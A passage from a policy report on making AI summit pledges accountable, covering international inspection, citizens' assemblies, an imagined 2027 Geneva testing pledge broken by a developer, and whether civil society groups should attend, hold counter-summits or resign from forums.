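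The political problem is at least as hard. The United States and China would have to admit inspectors to their data centres, and the threat of losing chips would do little to deter a country that controls their supply. The IAEA had similar trouble. North Korea left the nuclear non-proliferation treaty in 2003, and the agency's board formally found Iran in breach of its duties in June 2025, years after the conduct occurred. Rost still rated the IAEA's accountability as strong, but gave it a lower mark for its power to correct the problems its inspectors found.

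The leaders of Norway and Finland have asked governments to explore creating an international institution, but a full inspectorate is probably years away. Governments could start smaller by sharing incident reports or jointly testing models that companies volunteer. The safety institutes have tried joint testing, and Rost notes that the United States weakened their network by withdrawing from the tests.

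### Citizens' assemblies

Citizens' assemblies address a different weakness. Because their members come from a lottery, neither a company nor a campaign group can choose them. Several organisers have tried this, or something close to it, on AI:

- **United Kingdom, 2023.** The campaign group Connected by Data brought together 11 members of the public to follow the AI Fringe, a set of events held around the Bletchley summit.
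- **Belgium, 2024.** The government invited 60 randomly chosen people to discuss AI over three weekends during its presidency of the Council of the European Union.
- **Four countries, 2023.** Meta and Stanford University organised online discussions about chatbots with about 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States.
- **United States, 2023.** Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to suggest and vote on principles for a chatbot, then trained a small model on the result.

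The Anthropic project had the most direct effect on a model, although participants voted online rather than deliberating as an assembly would. The company chose the question, turned the votes into training instructions and had no duty to use the result in its products. The Belgian panel had government backing, but its recommendations were only advisory.

Anthropic trains its models on a written list of principles that it calls a constitution. In *Public Constitutional AI*, Abiri (2024) argues that a private company lacks the authority to settle political questions for everyone, and proposes that citizens draft the constitution through assemblies, hearings and online consultations. Developers would have to train every frontier model in the country on it, and special AI courts would help apply it.

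That would add the consequences that ordinary assemblies lack. But Abiri calls the proposal a thought experiment because it assumes that training on a constitution works as developers claim. It would also be hard to carry out in more than a few countries. A developer might train a separate version of its model for each of three large markets, but not for 190 countries, so people in small states could end up with a constitution that Americans or Europeans wrote.

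A modest version would be more practical for a summit. A panel chosen by lot from several continents could question company executives and officials about their past promises and publish its conclusions before the leaders met. It would have no power to punish anyone, but its members would have less reason than most guests to protect their relationship with the host.

### An imagined pledge in Geneva

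Suppose a developer promises at the Geneva summit in June 2027 to give an independent evaluator 30 days to test every new frontier model before release, and to publish the results. In October it gives an evaluator ten days to test a new model and then releases it.

Under current practice, the public may never find out how long the outside testing lasted. The company's report on the model mentions the testing but not its length, and the evaluator has signed a confidentiality agreement. If the evaluator is the British institute, it has no obligation to tell Parliament. Rost notes that it does not even have to report a company that refuses access altogether.

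A journalist who learns about the ten days can ask for an explanation, but the company can say the testing was appropriate and decline to say more. The Swiss officials who ran the summit have moved to other jobs. The 2028 host has its own theme and may not want to embarrass a company whose chief executive it hopes will attend. The company suffers a few bad headlines at most, so this arrangement rates as failing.

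Now suppose the Swiss government has adopted the reforms. A public register lists the promise, the executive responsible for it, the 30-day minimum and the evidence that would show compliance, which is a dated statement from the evaluator. The evaluator's contract allows it to file that statement. An independent monitor sees the shortfall within weeks and marks the promise in red.

At a review in December, the executive has to answer questions from governments, researchers and civil society groups. The company may have a decent explanation. Perhaps the new model fixed a security flaw that criminals were already exploiting, and waiting another 20 days would have done more harm. The executive can make that case, and the questioners can ask why the company did not tell anyone in October.

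If a company's explanation is poor, the organisers can refuse it a speaking slot at the next summit. Losing the slot matters to a firm that values meeting heads of government, so the arrangement is an improvement, although a large developer could stay away and lose little.

State law could add a firmer consequence. If the company had copied the 30-day promise into its published safety framework, California could seek a fine of up to $1 million for breaking it. From 2028, an auditor under the Illinois law could check the dates, and the arrangement might then rate as adequate. A summit could ask companies to put each promise into whichever document legally binds them at home.

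The reforms would also change what companies were willing to promise. A developer that expected a monitor to count the days might promise evaluators "sufficient time" instead of 30 days, and nobody could show that it had broken that promise. The register would help only if the hosts refused to list promises that nobody could check. That would mean shorter announcements and some friction with chief executives in Geneva.

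### Taking part or staying out

Until hosts adopt such rules, civil society groups have to decide whether to attend. A month before the New Delhi summit, the AI Now Institute, which had been admitted to the leaders' meeting at Bletchley, asked, "Should we even engage?"

The institute was doubtful because it thought that campaigners had more success in national politics and in local fights over data centres, and that summits could distract them from this work. A small charity that spends two months preparing for a summit has two months less for court cases or planning objections. The institute also thought that campaigners' presence at summits could help to legitimise voluntary promises that leave companies free to carry on as before.

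However, the institute also observed that summits had sometimes opened arguments their hosts did not intend. Bletchley's focus on future dangers provoked a debate about present ones, and the Paris theme of public interest AI gave campaigners a chance to talk about monopoly. The institute acknowledged that news coverage of Paris was mostly about President Macron promoting French companies. In the end it worked with two other organisations on a series of interviews that challenged the New Delhi summit's themes, rather than boycotting the summit or relying on its official programme.

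Others have organised their own events. The Workers' AI Counter Summit in Dublin was planned as a two-day meeting around the Irish government's summit in October 2026, with groups including Oxfam and ARTICLE 19, which defends free expression. John Bohan of the Communications Workers' Union, one of the organisers, told Carolan that the counter-summit would be far more representative of how AI affects workers and communities, and called the wider debate "massively one-sided in favor of corporate interests". Four months earlier, critics of the G7 had met in Geneva to discuss AI and inequality, according to Swissinfo's *Geneva G7 counter-summit debates perils of AI* (2026).

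The organisers of a counter-summit can choose the subject and the speakers, which they can rarely do at the official event. But ministers and executives do not have to attend or respond. The counter-summit may also attract mostly people who already agree with one another, a fault its organisers also see in the official summit.

An organisation can take part in both an official summit and a counter-summit. The Communications Workers' Union helped to organise the Dublin counter-summit and also had a representative on the official programme. This let the union address officials at the summit and make its case at greater length at the counter-summit. A union with members and its own income can do this more easily than a charity that depends on the host's goodwill.

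Resigning from a forum can also publicise a problem in a way that staying cannot. Access Now resigned from the Partnership on AI in 2020, saying that it had not seen the Partnership change its member companies' behaviour. The resignation drew attention to the problem because Access Now, as a former member, could describe what had happened. Access Now was still willing to take part in other forums, and attended the Paris summit five years later.

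Companies have much more power than civil society groups when they walk out, because a summit on frontier AI would lose much of its purpose without the leading developers, whereas governments can still sign the same declaration if those groups are absent. A walkout by civil society groups mainly threatens the host's reputation, so the threat is stronger when many of them act together and when the host has publicly promised to include them, as the Swiss government has.

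Before accepting an invitation, groups could use that promise to ask for the draft declaration while governments can still change it, and for written reasons if the host rejects their comments. A host that agreed would give them some real influence. If it refused, they could publish the refusal and spend the travel money at home instead of attending.
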